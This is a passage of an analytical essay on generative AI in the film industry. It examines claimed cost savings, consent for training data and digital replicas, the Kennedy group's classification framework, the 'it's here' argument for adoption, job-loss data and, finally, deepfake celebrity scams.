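She wasn't talking about AI or comparing anything with it, but this is the most concrete thing she said about how the film was made, and she clearly admired it. Bullock also described budget cuts and reduced fees, and said that British tax incentives had made the film affordable. An AI-generated house would have been an obvious way to save money, so somebody with a say in the budget thought the real one was worth paying for. Neither Bullock nor Abdy said whether the production used AI elsewhere.

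### The savings, and whose work they come from

Netflix has used generative AI more widely than any other company that has published a figure. In July its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said that about 300 of its titles had used such tools, mostly after filming. He told investors that Netflix was making "higher quality output more quickly and efficiently" than traditional methods would allow. He gave no figure for the saving, and he was presenting the company's results, so he had little reason to discuss problems.

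AI Magazine (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that generative AI could cut the cost of making film and television by about 30%.

The largest claimed saving is for Doug Liman's thriller about the inventor of Bitcoin, starring Casey Affleck and Gal Gadot. The producer Ryan Kavanaugh told TheWrap that the film would have cost more than $300 million by ordinary means and that AI had cut this to $70 million. Фильм Про, citing Variety, reported that by October he was comparing the same $70 million with $200 million. That lowered the claimed saving from about three-quarters to about two-thirds.

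Kavanaugh has an obvious interest in claiming a large number. He co-founded Acme AI & FX, the company that produced the film, which has ten more projects planned and has been showing its methods to studios. The $300 million starting figure is also doubtful. The script has some 200 locations, from Antarctica to Las Vegas, and Kavanaugh himself called it "unproducible" by conventional means. A producer without AI would have cut most of those locations or dropped the film rather than spend that much.

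Liman filmed for 20 days on a stage in a former car showroom in West London. The crew wrapped the stage entirely in gray after blue and green gave poor results. The actors wore their real costumes and climbed real stairs and platforms. Overhead lamps lit everything evenly, and AI supplies the locations and final lighting afterwards.

The production designer, Oliver Scholl, began with drawings and 3D models, and his team fed those images to the software. The cinematographer, Henry Braham, lit virtual versions of the sets before filming started. The producers say they will leave the actors' performances as filmed. Casey Affleck compared the work to acting in a Broadway play, because everyone on set was concentrating on the performances.

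The producers' description of Liman's film as "fully-generated" is misleading. People wrote it, designed it and acted in it, and AI generates the world around the actors. The film does well on the question of who makes the decisions, and better than its publicity suggests.

Doug Liman's film does less well when judged by whose work AI replaces. The production employed 107 cast members and 154 crew, which is normal for an independent film, and planned to use 55 AI artists during 30 weeks of post-production. But the set had no ordinary lighting department. The A.V. Club's *Reports from Doug Liman's Big Gray AI Movie Box sound bleak* compares the method with Disney's video-wall stages, where paid artists create the backgrounds, and expects Liman's film to be more generic.

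Kavanaugh's October figures suggest that most of the savings came from spending below the line, which covers crew, equipment and stages. He said this spending had fallen from $130 million to $35 million, which accounts for $95 million of the $130 million he claims to have saved. Not all of that would have been wages, since it includes flights, timber and lamp hire. But wages are a large part of below-the-line spending, and a saving of that size would be hard to make without employing fewer people or employing them for less time.

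*The Limits of Disruption*, an academic study of the visual effects trade, describes an earlier pilot in which artists hoped AI would make them more efficient, worried about copyright and insecure work, and insisted that it could not replace their judgement. The pilot took place before OpenAI and Adobe released their advanced video generators, so the artists may be less confident now.

### Who consented

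Consent matters both for the people whose films and pictures are used to train an AI model and for the people whose faces or voices it may reproduce. A filmmaker can have consent from one group without having it from the other.

Ben Affleck founded InterPositive in 2022 and sold it to Netflix in March 2026. Netflix did not disclose the price at the time, but eNCA later put it at $587 million, for a business with fewer than 20 employees. InterPositive took unusual care over its training material. Its tools adjust colours, apply effects and reframe shots in an existing film (Bloomberg Government, *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business*, 2026).

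In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck says his team filmed its own training footage on a soundstage and concentrated on filmmaking techniques "rather than performances". The statement is part of a sales announcement. If it is accurate, InterPositive trained on its own footage and so avoided the complaint that the studios have brought against Midjourney.

A production can then train the model further on its dailies, the raw footage from each day's shooting, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup*. Much of that footage shows actors. The tools are advertised partly as a way to replace missing shots. Nobody needs an actor's permission to generate a shot of an empty doorway, but to replace a missing close-up, the software would have to generate something the actor never did.

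Affleck has also said that the tools remove the "logistical, difficult, technical stuff" that gets in a filmmaker's way, as Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026) reports. That is attractive to a director, but many of the people on a set are employed to do that technical work.

Asteria, a studio co-founded by the actor Natasha Lyonne, trains its video model, Marey, only on openly licensed work, while OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 have drawn complaints for collecting training material from the web, according to Fortune (2025).

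"As Deep as the Grave" concerns the second kind of consent. The film follows two archaeologists in Arizona, and its director, Coerte Voorhees, had cast Val Kilmer as a priest, Father Fintan. Kilmer became too ill to work and died in 2025 without filming a scene. The filmmakers did not recast the part, and later built a digital replica of him from family photographs and voice recordings. They showed it in a trailer at CinemaCon on 15 April 2026, as TechRadar's *'Don’t fear the dead, and don’t fear me'* reported.

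Good Morning America (2026) reported that Kilmer's estate approved the project, supplied material and received payment. The payment followed the actors' union's guidelines, according to CFJC Today's *Val Kilmer Digitally Resurrected Through AI For New Film Role* (2026), and Kilmer's daughter Mercedes said that he had seen new technology as a way to expand storytelling. Kilmer's character, Father Fintan, has tuberculosis, and the producer John Voorhees says on the company's own site, Vladar's *As Deep As The Grave*, that the damage throat cancer had done to Kilmer's voice suited the character.

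All this makes the replica about as well authorised as one of a dead actor can be. But Kilmer had agreed to play the priest himself, not to let others do it with his face. An actor decides when to pause, what to hold back and how a line should sound, and here the filmmakers made those decisions for him. His daughter's account of his views is the best evidence of what he would have wanted, though it is second-hand and the family's estate was paid.

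Burkett (2026), in *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?*, asks whether a recreation like this can harm a dead person. Even if it can't, it affects a living actor who would otherwise have played Father Fintan. The film passes Abdy's test because its storytellers wanted the replica and used it to tell their story. Most objections to the film concern things she left out.

Liman's film may involve replicas made with less permission. *Doug Liman’s ‘Bitcoin’ Movie Brings AI-Likeness of Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), published in May by the fan site Netflix Junkie, a weak source, reported that the film also shows AI likenesses of Vladimir Putin and Eric Trump. If the report is right, the production generated other people's faces while leaving its own actors' performances alone.

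### The Kennedy group's framework

In August 2026 a group of filmmakers and technologists published "Human Generative Workflows", a more detailed answer to the question of who decides. The producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, the dean of the American Film Institute, had been convening the group privately since November 2023. The Ankler's *First Look* printed the document after a meeting of about 120 people. Most of the participants remain anonymous. The document is a proposal and does not bind any studio or union.

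The paper criticizes the use of the term "AI" for everything from noise reduction to a generated performance that replaces an actor. It proposes three categories for the AI used to make a film's final footage. "Utility" tools do tasks with a correct answer, such as rotoscoping and wire removal. In a "human generative workflow", artists use generative models inside ordinary production software and control the result in detail. "Machine generative" material comes from prompts alone, or consists of generated likenesses, voices, performances or stories that substitute for human creative work.

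The group's criterion is human control over the specific things that appear on screen, regardless of how much AI was used or how imaginative the prompt was. Its main example, which it counts entirely as human work, is "Dear Upstairs Neighbors", a six-minute cartoon in which AI models generated every frame. About 45 people worked on it. They painted the concept art by hand, trained small models on their own paintings and gave the software rough animation to follow. Where the results were wrong, they painted over them and trained the models again.

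Google has a stake in that conclusion. Researchers from its AI company, DeepMind, helped make the cartoon, and a Google vice-president took part in the group's meetings. The example is still good because anyone can see from the method where the artists intervened.

Liman's film is harder to classify. Scholl defends it by saying that ordinary users give the software only words, while his team gives it pictures they have already designed. But the group says that a prompt can include pictures and that creative inputs do not settle the matter. The deciding factor is how much the artists control the output. That depends on what Liman's AI artists do during their 30 weeks, which can't be inferred from the set.

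Kilmer's replica is even harder to place in the group's categories. John Voorhees describes making it as a patient, artistic process, which sounds like a human generative workflow. But the group says such workflows are not for replacing actors, and it puts generated performances that replace them in the machine category.

The document's claim about copyright is too strong. It labels human generative workflows "copyrightable", but under the US Copyright Office guidance it quotes, officials must judge each case separately, and protection covers only what people contributed. A film could pass the group's test of control and still contain shots that its owner can't protect.

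The group leaves aside training data, consent and the effect on jobs, which it says deserve their own discussion. It does suggest starting talks on consent with generated versions of actors, where it thinks agreement is closest. So its framework improves on Abdy's test mainly where her test was already strongest, by defining much more clearly what it means for a storyteller to control a tool. It covers everyone else nearly as little as her test does.

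The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences makes a similar distinction in its Oscar rules. From 2027, the rules exclude AI-generated actors and scripts that people did not demonstrably write. They do not ban other uses of AI, and Binns and Thomas note that voters will judge whether people substantively directed the creative work.

### What audiences accept

Audiences are less enthusiastic than producers. Semafor reports that 55% of Americans in a Gallup poll think AI makes for worse art than people produce on their own, and it describes the finding as covering any creative work that AI touches. That would include films with no human actors as well as films where AI only erased a wire, which may not bother people who dislike the idea of replacing actors.

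Younger people use AI a great deal but are no easier to win over. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) reported in November that there was still a lot of opposition among them to its use in entertainment.

Semafor attributes part of the distaste to "slop", the cheap generated videos that fill social media and are most people's main experience of AI images. A producer in Kennedy's group goes further, telling The Ankler that audiences who say they are against AI mean purely machine-made content. That claim suits producers, but it may be true. The Gallup figure can't settle the question, but a poll could test the claim by describing each use of AI separately and asking people which ones would put them off a film.

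Some filmmakers treat the absence of AI as a selling point. The credits of the 2024 horror film "Heretic" state that its makers used no generative AI, and the credits of the 2025 series "Pluribus" include the line "This show was made by humans." The people who added these statements evidently thought some viewers would care, though neither statement is evidence that they do.

By late July, "Young Washington", which uses AI-generated backdrops, had taken more than $40 million in ticket sales, about twice what it cost to make. Its actors are real and gave their own performances, so its success is little evidence of how audiences would receive a replica or a synthetic performer. It does show that a film with generated scenery can still draw an audience, at least when the cast includes a well-known actor such as Ben Kingsley.

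## The argument that Hollywood must adopt AI because it is here

Erwin's generated backdrops may give a director a practical reason to try AI, but Bullock gave a different reason for accepting it. She said "it's here" twice, and each time went straight on to what "we have to" do about it. But the fact that something exists is not a reason to adopt it. Telephone fraud also exists, and the usual advice is to hang up on callers who attempt it. To get from "it's here" to "lean into it", a listener has to supply several more claims.

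The argument below is a reconstruction. Bullock did not set it out, and neither did anyone else who made a similar remark.

1. People already use AI, and nobody is going to withdraw it.
2. People who understand AI can steer it better than people who refuse it.
3. Understanding AI requires using it.
4. The people asked to use AI will share in what it earns or saves.

So Hollywood should lean in.

Bullock stated only the first claim, and only half of it, since "it's here" doesn't address the future. Her list of observing, understanding and using AI hints at the two middle claims. She did not say that everybody would share the gains, but without that claim, people who followed her advice could be helping to build something that leaves them worse off. Some reporters filled in the gaps. The Express Tribune reported that she had suggested ignoring the trend "would be futile". She did not say this,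 though it is a natural reading of her remarks.

### Witherspoon and Moore

The actor and producer Reese Witherspoon had made a similar case on Instagram a day before the summit. *Reese Witherspoon warns AI is three times more likely to replace women* (Kornick, 2026) reports that she described a meeting of ten women from her book club, of whom three used AI and only one thought she was using it properly. According to the radio station WFMD, she said that without some early understanding a technology "just speeds past you". In her caption, quoted in TheWrap's *Reese Witherspoon Warns Women ‘Are Not Keeping Up’ With Men*, she promised to learn all she could about AI and share what she learned with her 30.5 million followers.

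Witherspoon had been making this argument since at least 2024, when she told women that AI was "here to stay, so get used to it", according to The A.V. Club's *Sandra Bullock thinks we need to make peace with our AI overlords*. In September 2025 she told Glamour that AI was the future of filmmaking and that people could lament it, "but the change is here". She added that human creativity would always matter most in art, although the physical making of things "might diminish".

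Unlike Bullock, Witherspoon was mainly telling individual women how to avoid falling behind other workers. Such advice can help one person but do little for a whole profession, because if every assistant in an office learns the same software, none of them has an advantage over the rest.

Demi Moore came closest to stating the whole argument. She was on the Cannes Film Festival jury, and at its press conference on 12 May a Variety reporter asked her how AI was affecting the business and whether enough was being done to regulate it. She answered that "AI is here" and that fighting it is "a battle that we will lose", so finding ways to work with it is "a more valuable path to take", according to TheWrap's *Demi Moore Thinks Hollywood Must Find Ways to Work With AI* (2026).

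Moore also said that the industry was "probably not" doing enough to protect itself. Reuters' *Ahead of Cannes opening, Demi Moore calls fighting AI a losing battle* (2026) gave both parts of her answer equal weight, reporting that she wanted the industry to work with AI and to protect itself from it. But Moore went on to say that there "really isn't anything to fear", because art comes from the soul and no technology can recreate that. This is hard to reconcile with her worry about protection. Even if she is right about art, a studio could still use AI to replace extras in a crowd.

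The Scottish screenwriter Paul Laverty, who sat on the same jury, wanted to know who owns the technology. No Film School's *Demi Moore and Paul Laverty Clash Over AI at Cannes* reports his argument that the owners of the large AI companies decide how the technology works and then assume the rest of the world will go along. He asked for AI to be more transparent and democratic. Outlook India reported that Guillermo del Toro, the director of "Pan's Labyrinth", expressed contempt for people who think an app can make art.

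### Witherspoon's statistics

Bullock and Moore gave no figures, but Witherspoon wrote in her caption that the jobs women hold are "3x more likely to be automated by AI" and that women use AI "at a rate 25% lower than men on average". Fortune's *Women are avoiding the very technology that threatens them most* has almost the same two sentences, so she probably took them from there or from a source they both used.

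The claim about automation goes back to a May 2025 study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, and NASK, a Polish research institute. The study used nearly 30,000 job descriptions to estimate which occupations generative AI could affect most. In high-income countries, the occupations at highest risk account for 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's (Rogelberg, *AI in the workplace is nearly 3 times more likely to take*, 2025), a ratio of about 2.7, which Witherspoon could fairly round to three. Worldwide, the shares are 4.7% and 2.4% (UN News, *AI threatens one in four jobs*, 2025), a ratio of about two.

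The study measures exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI might be able to do, so neither ratio gives the chance that a woman will lose her job. According to the study, few jobs consist entirely of tasks that current AI could automate, and most exposed jobs will probably change rather than disappear. More than nine in ten women's jobs in rich countries fall outside the highest-risk group.

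Women's jobs are more exposed to AI mainly because so many women do clerical work, so the study's findings have little bearing on acting. They apply more to a production coordinator who spends her day on schedules and travel bookings than to an actor like Witherspoon.

A newer ILO brief, from March 2026, counts occupations instead of jobs. It places 16% of female-dominated occupations in the highest exposure categories, compared with 3% of male-dominated ones. That gap is wider than Witherspoon's, but the ILO again expects AI to affect the quality of jobs more than their number, for example through heavier workloads and closer monitoring.

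The figure on AI use comes from research by Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, first published in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024). ggd.world's *Are women missing out on AI* gives the paper's estimate as 24.6%. An updated version covers 76 sources and more than 100 countries. *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) reports that 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI in the studies that surveyed both sexes, which had about 319,000 respondents.

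The 22% in that headline appears to be how much higher the men's rate is than the women's. In Witherspoon's terms, the women's rate is about 18% lower than the men's. The gap has also narrowed, to around 16% since early 2025. Her number was right for the original paper but somewhat high by the newer evidence, though Ethier's article came out two months after her post.

The two figures are supposed to show that women should use AI more to keep their jobs. Koning sees a benefit for workers who use AI to take on better-paid tasks, but he told Rogelberg that employers are responsible for closing the gap and should set clear rules and provide the tools. Even a secretary who uses a chatbot well may lose her job if her employer's software can do her filing.

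### Whether AI will stay

When Bullock said "it's here", OpenAI's Sora, one of the best-known AI video apps, was ten days from closing. OpenAI had announced the closure on 24 March. Sora began as a video-generation model in early 2024, and in September 2025 OpenAI launched an app that let people put themselves into short videos. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership* noted that the app had fallen from first place on Apple's chart of free apps in October to 126th.

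OpenAI set 26 April as the last day for the Sora app and 24 September for the API that gave other companies' software access to the model, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that Sora had alarmed Hollywood when it appeared. Its closure is a fair objection to the view that AI products only ever advance. The A.V. Club found it "interesting" that celebrities were promoting AI just as OpenAI was shutting its "Hollywood-killer" and Oracle was laying off 30,000 people.

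However, OpenAI closed Sora to save money and computing power for other work, not because it had concluded that AI video had no future. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* cites a spokesperson who said the Sora team would keep researching how to simulate the physical world, to train robots. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had warned staff against "side quests".

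Other companies' video models also remained available. In *Why Hollywood Worries About AI*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who spoke at the Sundance festival in early 2026, lists Veo, Runway, Kling, Ray and Hailuo alongside Sora. Anyone who wanted to make a fake "Practical Magic 2" trailer after April could use one of those other models.

The history of recorded music more strongly supports Moore's view that resistance fails. Around 2000, the band Metallica and the record companies sued Napster, a service for sharing songs without paying. They won, and Napster went bankrupt. But *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) recounts that file-sharing continued elsewhere and that the price of recorded music fell until services such as Spotify could offer nearly all of it for a small monthly fee.

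AI video generation is therefore very likely to stay, but any particular product may be discontinued, which matters to a studio deciding how much to depend on one supplier. A company that had rebuilt its effects work around the Sora app would have had about a month to find a replacement.

"Here" also covers a wide range of uses. Netflix uses generative AI widely, while several traditional studios were officially still holding back in July 2026. Hollywood can't make video models disappear, but a studio can still decide not to generate its crowds with AI, and a director can still ask for a real house instead of a generated one. Moore's losing battle is against the technology's existence, but most people in film who object to AI are fighting over particular uses, and the examples of Sora and Napster don't show that they will lose.

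### Refusal and bargaining as ways to steer

Workers can refuse AI until they get better terms, a third option besides the two Moore presented, fighting AI and working with it. Actors and writers both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and influenced how studios would use the technology without having to adopt it themselves.

The film crews' union IATSE takes a similar approach. It monitors new systems, trains its members in them and bargains over how productions use them. Jillian Arnold, who follows technology for the union, spoke on a panel at the University of California, Irvine, in October 2026. UCI School of Social Ecology's *Rewriting Hollywood’s digital script* quotes her as saying that crew members "aren't opposed to new tools" but refuse to let technology erase their craft. Jack Lerner, a law professor on the same panel, said that the law moves slowly and that collective bargaining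 and copyright policy would have to act as guardrails in the meantime.

Sora also shows how much influence a partner can expect. Its launch led to what Axios describes as intense conversations with people whose work it might copy, and eventually to a deal with Disney, which agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Disney could bargain because it owned characters that OpenAI wanted and could withhold them.

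But OpenAI then dropped the product, ending the partnership. A Disney spokesperson said the company respects OpenAI's decision, according to City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset*. Few people in Hollywood could have embraced AI more than Disney had, yet Disney could not keep the product going. Laverty's question about ownership applies here, since OpenAI owned the model and made the decision.

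Defenders of adopting AI can reply that refusal only works if enough people join. A visual effects artist who turns down AI work will probably lose the job to somebody who accepts it. If all the artists refuse together, the studio has to negotiate, so an individual can be right to adopt a tool that the profession as a whole would do better to resist for a while. Workers usually form unions for this reason. Advice about what "we" should do is therefore ambiguous, since it may be wise for each person but not for the group.

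Ng raises a more serious objection to refusing AI, suggesting that some other place may become the centre of entertainment if Hollywood does not adapt. An American union contract does not bind a studio in another country, and much production has already left California for cheaper places. If refusing AI raised costs in Los Angeles, more production could leave.

Even so, Ng, who wants Hollywood to use AI, thinks the AI industry has handled this badly. He writes that celebrities felt they could choose whether to join social media, whereas AI feels forced on them, partly because some AI leaders describe it as unstoppable. He does not think this message has encouraged people to adopt AI, which counts against opening an argument for it with "it's here".

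Refusing AI works best for people who control something a studio cannot easily get elsewhere, such as a star's face, a famous character or the labour of a whole crew. Knowing the tools helps them bargain, which is why IATSE trains its members. Understanding AI therefore helps people steer its use, though many of those best placed to do so can also refuse it.

### Understanding without adopting

The day after the summit, Heath Andrews, who writes for the pop-culture site Nerdbot, argued that people can understand AI without adopting it. In *Sandra Bullock's Comments About A.I. Show the Danger of Ignorance* (Andrews, 2026), he writes that there is a "huge difference" between leaning into AI and observing and understanding it. He thinks people should study AI to see how destructive it is to creative work and to the livelihoods of those who do it.

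Understanding AI does not logically require adopting it. A union lawyer can learn how voice cloning works and what it costs without cloning anyone's voice. Bullock lists observing, understanding and leaning in separately, and her list does not imply that the first two must lead to the third.

The reply is that people learn things from using AI that they don't learn from reading about it. Gyllenhaal had tried the tools she was given, so she could say that they did not work. A storyboard artist who uses an image generator for a week will learn which of her tasks it does well and where it fails, and knowing both will help her when a producer proposes to replace her. Witherspoon was asking for about this much with her phrase "little bits of learning."

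But after a week's trial, the artist can still advise the production against using the generator in the finished film. Gaining hands-on knowledge is a good reason to experiment with AI, but it doesn't show that Hollywood must adopt it.

In *Everyone's mad at Reese Witherspoon because she told women to learn AI*, Weeks draws a similar line between learning AI and learning to think critically about it. Weeks had welcomed Witherspoon's post and shared it at once, so this was a friendly correction. People who avoid AI may also have thought about it already, and have concerns that more practice with a chatbot would not settle. Koning's research suggests that women worry more than men about the ethics of AI, and that some fear colleagues will see them as cheating if they use it.

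Andrews is less convincing when he denies that AI is a tool. He argues that a hammer does what no bare hand could safely do, while AI does work that many people could do, only faster, more cheaply, and by taking from other people's work. But many ordinary tools, including the software that effects artists have used for decades, also do what people could do more slowly by hand. His complaint about taking other people's work is stronger, but it depends on how a company trained its model and would apply much less to one trained on licensed footage.

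He also says that Abdy immediately used Bullock's words to justify leaning into AI. Abdy did credit Bullock before calling AI a tool for storytellers. But both times she mentioned Bullock, she spoke more cautiously than Bullock had, talking about acknowledging and understanding AI and never repeating Bullock's phrase "lean into".

### Who gains and who loses

The actor Joshua Malina, known for the television series "Scandal", replied to Bullock on X, "Spoken like someone who is truly unconcerned about losing her job," The List reported. Bullock could be right even if her own job is secure, but Malina's remark points to the weakest part of the argument, the assumption that the people asked to adopt AI will share the gains.

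Bullock could gain from AI as both an actor and a producer. Audiences come to see her in particular, so a producer who wants a digital replica of her has a strong reason to ask her permission, and she can refuse or name a price. As a producer, she might benefit if AI lowered the effects bill on a film like "Practical Magic 2", even if she never let anyone copy her face. AI could also hurt her, since strangers already copy her face without asking, but that threatens her reputation and her fans more than her next role.

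Background actors are paid by the day to appear in scenes behind stars like Bullock. During the 2023 strike, actors worried that studios would replace background actors with AI models. Software can now fill a street with figures who resemble no real person, so the studio has no one to ask for consent. The right to refuse a replica is therefore worth very little to background actors, whose faces the audience isn't meant to notice, though it is worth a good deal to stars whose faces sell tickets.

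A performer with a famous voice can license it, much as Bullock can license her face. But many voice jobs, such as minor roles in dubbed films, require only a suitable voice, and a synthetic voice may be enough. Ng cites voice actors as an example of union members whose livelihoods AI threatens. Ellen Crawford, an actor who represented the union SAG-AFTRA at Irvine, objected to voice cloning without consent or fair pay, saying that faces and voices "are not raw data points".

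Visual effects artists can use the tools themselves, so "lean into it" is at least practical advice for them. Whether they gain depends on who benefits from the time saved. Suppose software cuts a week of tracing actors' outlines to a day. The artist is better off if somebody hires her for the other four days, or if she gets a week's pay for the one day. If not, the studio or effects company keeps the saving. Kate Fortmueller, a media scholar who spoke at Irvine, said that an "army of precarious human labor" behind digital effects already struggles with impossible schedules, which doesn't suggest that these workers have much power to claim the saving.

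It is hard to say what leaning in would involve for carpenters, painters and electricians. They can't license their faces or voices as actors can, and a generated set doesn't need to be built or painted. Liman's Bitcoin film did without an ordinary lighting department but planned to use AI artists, whose jobs an electrician would need to retrain for. Bullock praised the craftsmen who built the house for her film, and they are among the people with the most to lose if producers take her advice to mean generating the next one.

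Those who favour adoption answer that cheaper films could mean more films. If a thriller costs half as much to make, a studio might make two, and each would need actors and a crew. Ng hopes that AI will make video easier to create for millions of people. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports that Los Angeles County accounted for 12.3% of wide-release American films made for less than $20 million between 2022 and 2025, up from 8.3% over the previous three years. The economist Adam Fowler, who worked on the county's study, said that such films and newer digital formats use the same crews, stages and suppliers. The county's share could have risen without more films being made, and the study does not link the change to AI.

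Ben Affleck goes further and calls predictions of mass job losses propaganda. "In fact, more people technically are being employed," he says in *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs* (Fore, 2026). That is not true of American film and television, though it may be true of the American economy as a whole, which was still adding jobs in the summer. Affleck also sold his AI company to Netflix, which makes him an unusually clear example of somebody in Hollywood who shared in the gains from AI.

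The history of music supports the objection as much as it supported Moore earlier. Listeners benefited greatly from streaming, but Politano writes that musicians had to rely on concerts and merchandise for their living because recordings earned so much less. Many ended up with a smaller share even after adapting to a technology that was there to stay.

### Film and television jobs

Politano, an economics writer, calculated in September 2026 that the American film and television industry had lost more than 100,000 jobs in four years, nearly a third of its total. Manfredi (2026) reported in *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 321,700 film and sound recording jobs in June, 3,600 fewer than in May. Broadcasters and content providers, which the bureau counts separately, had 336,900 jobs and were growing slightly.

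Los Angeles County, which has the most detailed local figures, averaged 92,454 private payroll jobs in film and television in 2025, 36.3% below the 2022 peak and 21.3% below 2019. Those percentages imply about 145,000 jobs at the peak and 117,000 in 2019, so slightly more than half of the fall since 2022 reversed the growth of the previous three years.

That growth came largely from streaming. American companies made 260 streaming series in 2019 and 539 in 2022, then cut back to 414 by 2025. The peak coincided with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so any comparison that starts there also includes the end of the streaming boom. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) starts there. It reports 200,000 lost jobs, which are real and match Politano's total for all creative industries, but the data do not show that AI caused the losses.

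Theatrical film production in Los Angeles County fell 52% between 2019 and 2025, and the county's researchers attribute more than three-quarters of that drop to lost market share, as films were made elsewhere. *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) reports a further decline in the third quarter of 2026, even though California had expanded its tax incentive. By then production spending was also falling internationally, so not every lost job had gone to another country.

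Several Hollywood unions commissioned a study of production trends and published it in October. The share of cast and crew on the major American studios' films who worked on films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72% to 43%. In television, the share fell from 86% to 58%, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*. The United States' share of film spending fell from 74% to 42%, according to Фильм Про's *Доля производства кино в США снизилась с 74% до 42%*. These changes took place over about 25 years, mostly before AI could generate usable footage.

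The unions have a reason to stress the move abroad, because the industry is pressing Congress for a federal tax incentive (Fuster, 2026, *Hollywood Spends More Than Half of Its Film Budgets Outside the US*). But the county's figures also suggest this shift, and "Practical Magic 2", which relied on British tax incentives, is an example of it.

Studios are also cutting back for their own reasons. In November, The Ankler's *Hollywood's $10B in Cuts Loom* (2026) described Disney, Skydance and Netflix as slashing costs and jobs. The merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. will probably bring more cuts, though estimates vary. *4,500 LA Film, TV Jobs at Risk in Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger* (2026) cites Los Angeles County's final report in August for its estimate of 4,500 jobs in the county over three years. Hall's later article puts the number at about 2,495 in Greater Los Angeles and 6,000 worldwide.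 Neither article explains the difference, and both numbers are forecasts of jobs at risk.

Miranda Banks, who wrote a book with Fortmueller on how streaming damaged Hollywood work, told the Irvine audience that AI "crashed into an industry already fractured". The order of events supports her, because jobs began to fall from their 2022 peak well before video generators were good enough for finished films.

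None of this rules out an effect from AI. Politano's best evidence for one is that every part of the digital arts has been losing jobs while in-person entertainment has kept growing. That pattern is consistent with AI replacing work done on screens, but also with audiences leaving television for social media, and he says the causes are hard to separate. Creative industries have lost about 50,000 jobs a year fairly steadily, even though AI improved enormously over that time, which suggests that other causes were responsible for most of the losses at first. The losses have sped up in recent months, and AI could be part of the reason.

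The available figures cannot show how large a part AI has played in the loss of film work. The county's researchers can see when a film moves elsewhere, but they do not measure whether a film that stays employs fewer people because software does some of the work. Payroll counts leave out the self-employed and can miss a freelance artist who is still employed but works half as many days. Studios also have reasons to keep quiet about their use of AI. Politano mentions the risks of a public backlash and of weakening their copyrights.

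A better test would compare the hours each department worked on similar productions with and without AI. Nobody has published such a comparison across the industry. The closest evidence is the savings claimed for single films, such as Liman's, and those claims come from people with a method to sell. Until someone makes the comparison, there is no support for saying that AI has taken a third of Hollywood's jobs, or that it has taken none.

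Malina's objection does not depend on the answer. Film workers were told to lean into AI after several years of losing work, when they had little power to demand a share of any savings. Bushman (2026), in *President Trump says ‘Hollywood is dead’*, found people in Los Angeles describing a "dying industry" a year after California increased its tax credit. A worker in that position may well adopt AI out of need, but that does not ensure she will be better off.

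### The size of the reaction

The List claimed that Bullock's comments "lit the internet aflame" and upset many of her fellow filmmakers. As evidence, it cited Malina's post and three posts by people it did not name, one of them mostly about Bullock's former husband. It also mentioned Scarlett Johansson, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Cate Blanchett, but they had signed a campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation", which was not a response to Bullock.

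Andrews called her remarks "shockingly stupid", and The A.V. Club mocked them. Their objections deserve an answer on their merits, but two critical articles and a handful of posts aren't enough to show what Hollywood thinks. Many other outlets just reported what she said. The Express Tribune called her stance measured, and Good Morning America's *Demi Moore says fight against AI is 'a battle'* (2026) quoted both her call to lean in and her call for caution.

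Witherspoon drew a more visible response, perhaps because people could reply directly under her post. The actors Kerry Washington and Ali Larter cheered her on, but some of her followers objected. One suggested that they could all learn how AI would replace actors and use up clean water. By July the run of celebrity endorsements was itself drawing comment. Caddy (2026) wrote in *Celebrities keep telling us to embrace AI* that the endorsements made her want to use AI less.

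Steven Zeitchik, who edits technology coverage at The Hollywood Reporter, told Good Morning America in May that more actors were starting to embrace AI cautiously, but that this was "still the exception, not the rule" and many were waiting to see how things turned out. He covers the subject professionally, so his impression is better evidence than a few posts on X, but it is one editor's view, not a survey of actors.

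## Harmful uses of an actor's face and voice

Many actors were still waiting to see how AI would turn out, but strangers were already using their faces. Bullock warned that some people would use AI "for evil" but gave no example. She may have been thinking of the people who impersonate her, or of no specific case.

### Deception, consent and injury

In an impostor scam, someone poses as a trusted or famous person to get money or personal data. The scammer deceives each victim individually, usually in private, and may continue for months. Many of these scams involve romance, but not all do. AARP's *Think Blake Shelton or Kevin Costner Is Really Messaging You?* describes a woman in Alabama who sent $17,500 in three wire transfers to enter a nonexistent contest to become the country singer Blake Shelton's fan of the year.

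In a false endorsement, a scammer makes a deepfake of a famous person recommending a product and shows it to as many people as possible, without building a relationship with any of them. AARP, an organisation for older Americans that runs a fraud helpline, lists fakes of Elon Musk promoting cryptocurrency investments and Bill Gates describing bogus Alzheimer's cures. Victims may lose only the price of a useless pill, but they can lose their savings to a false investment.

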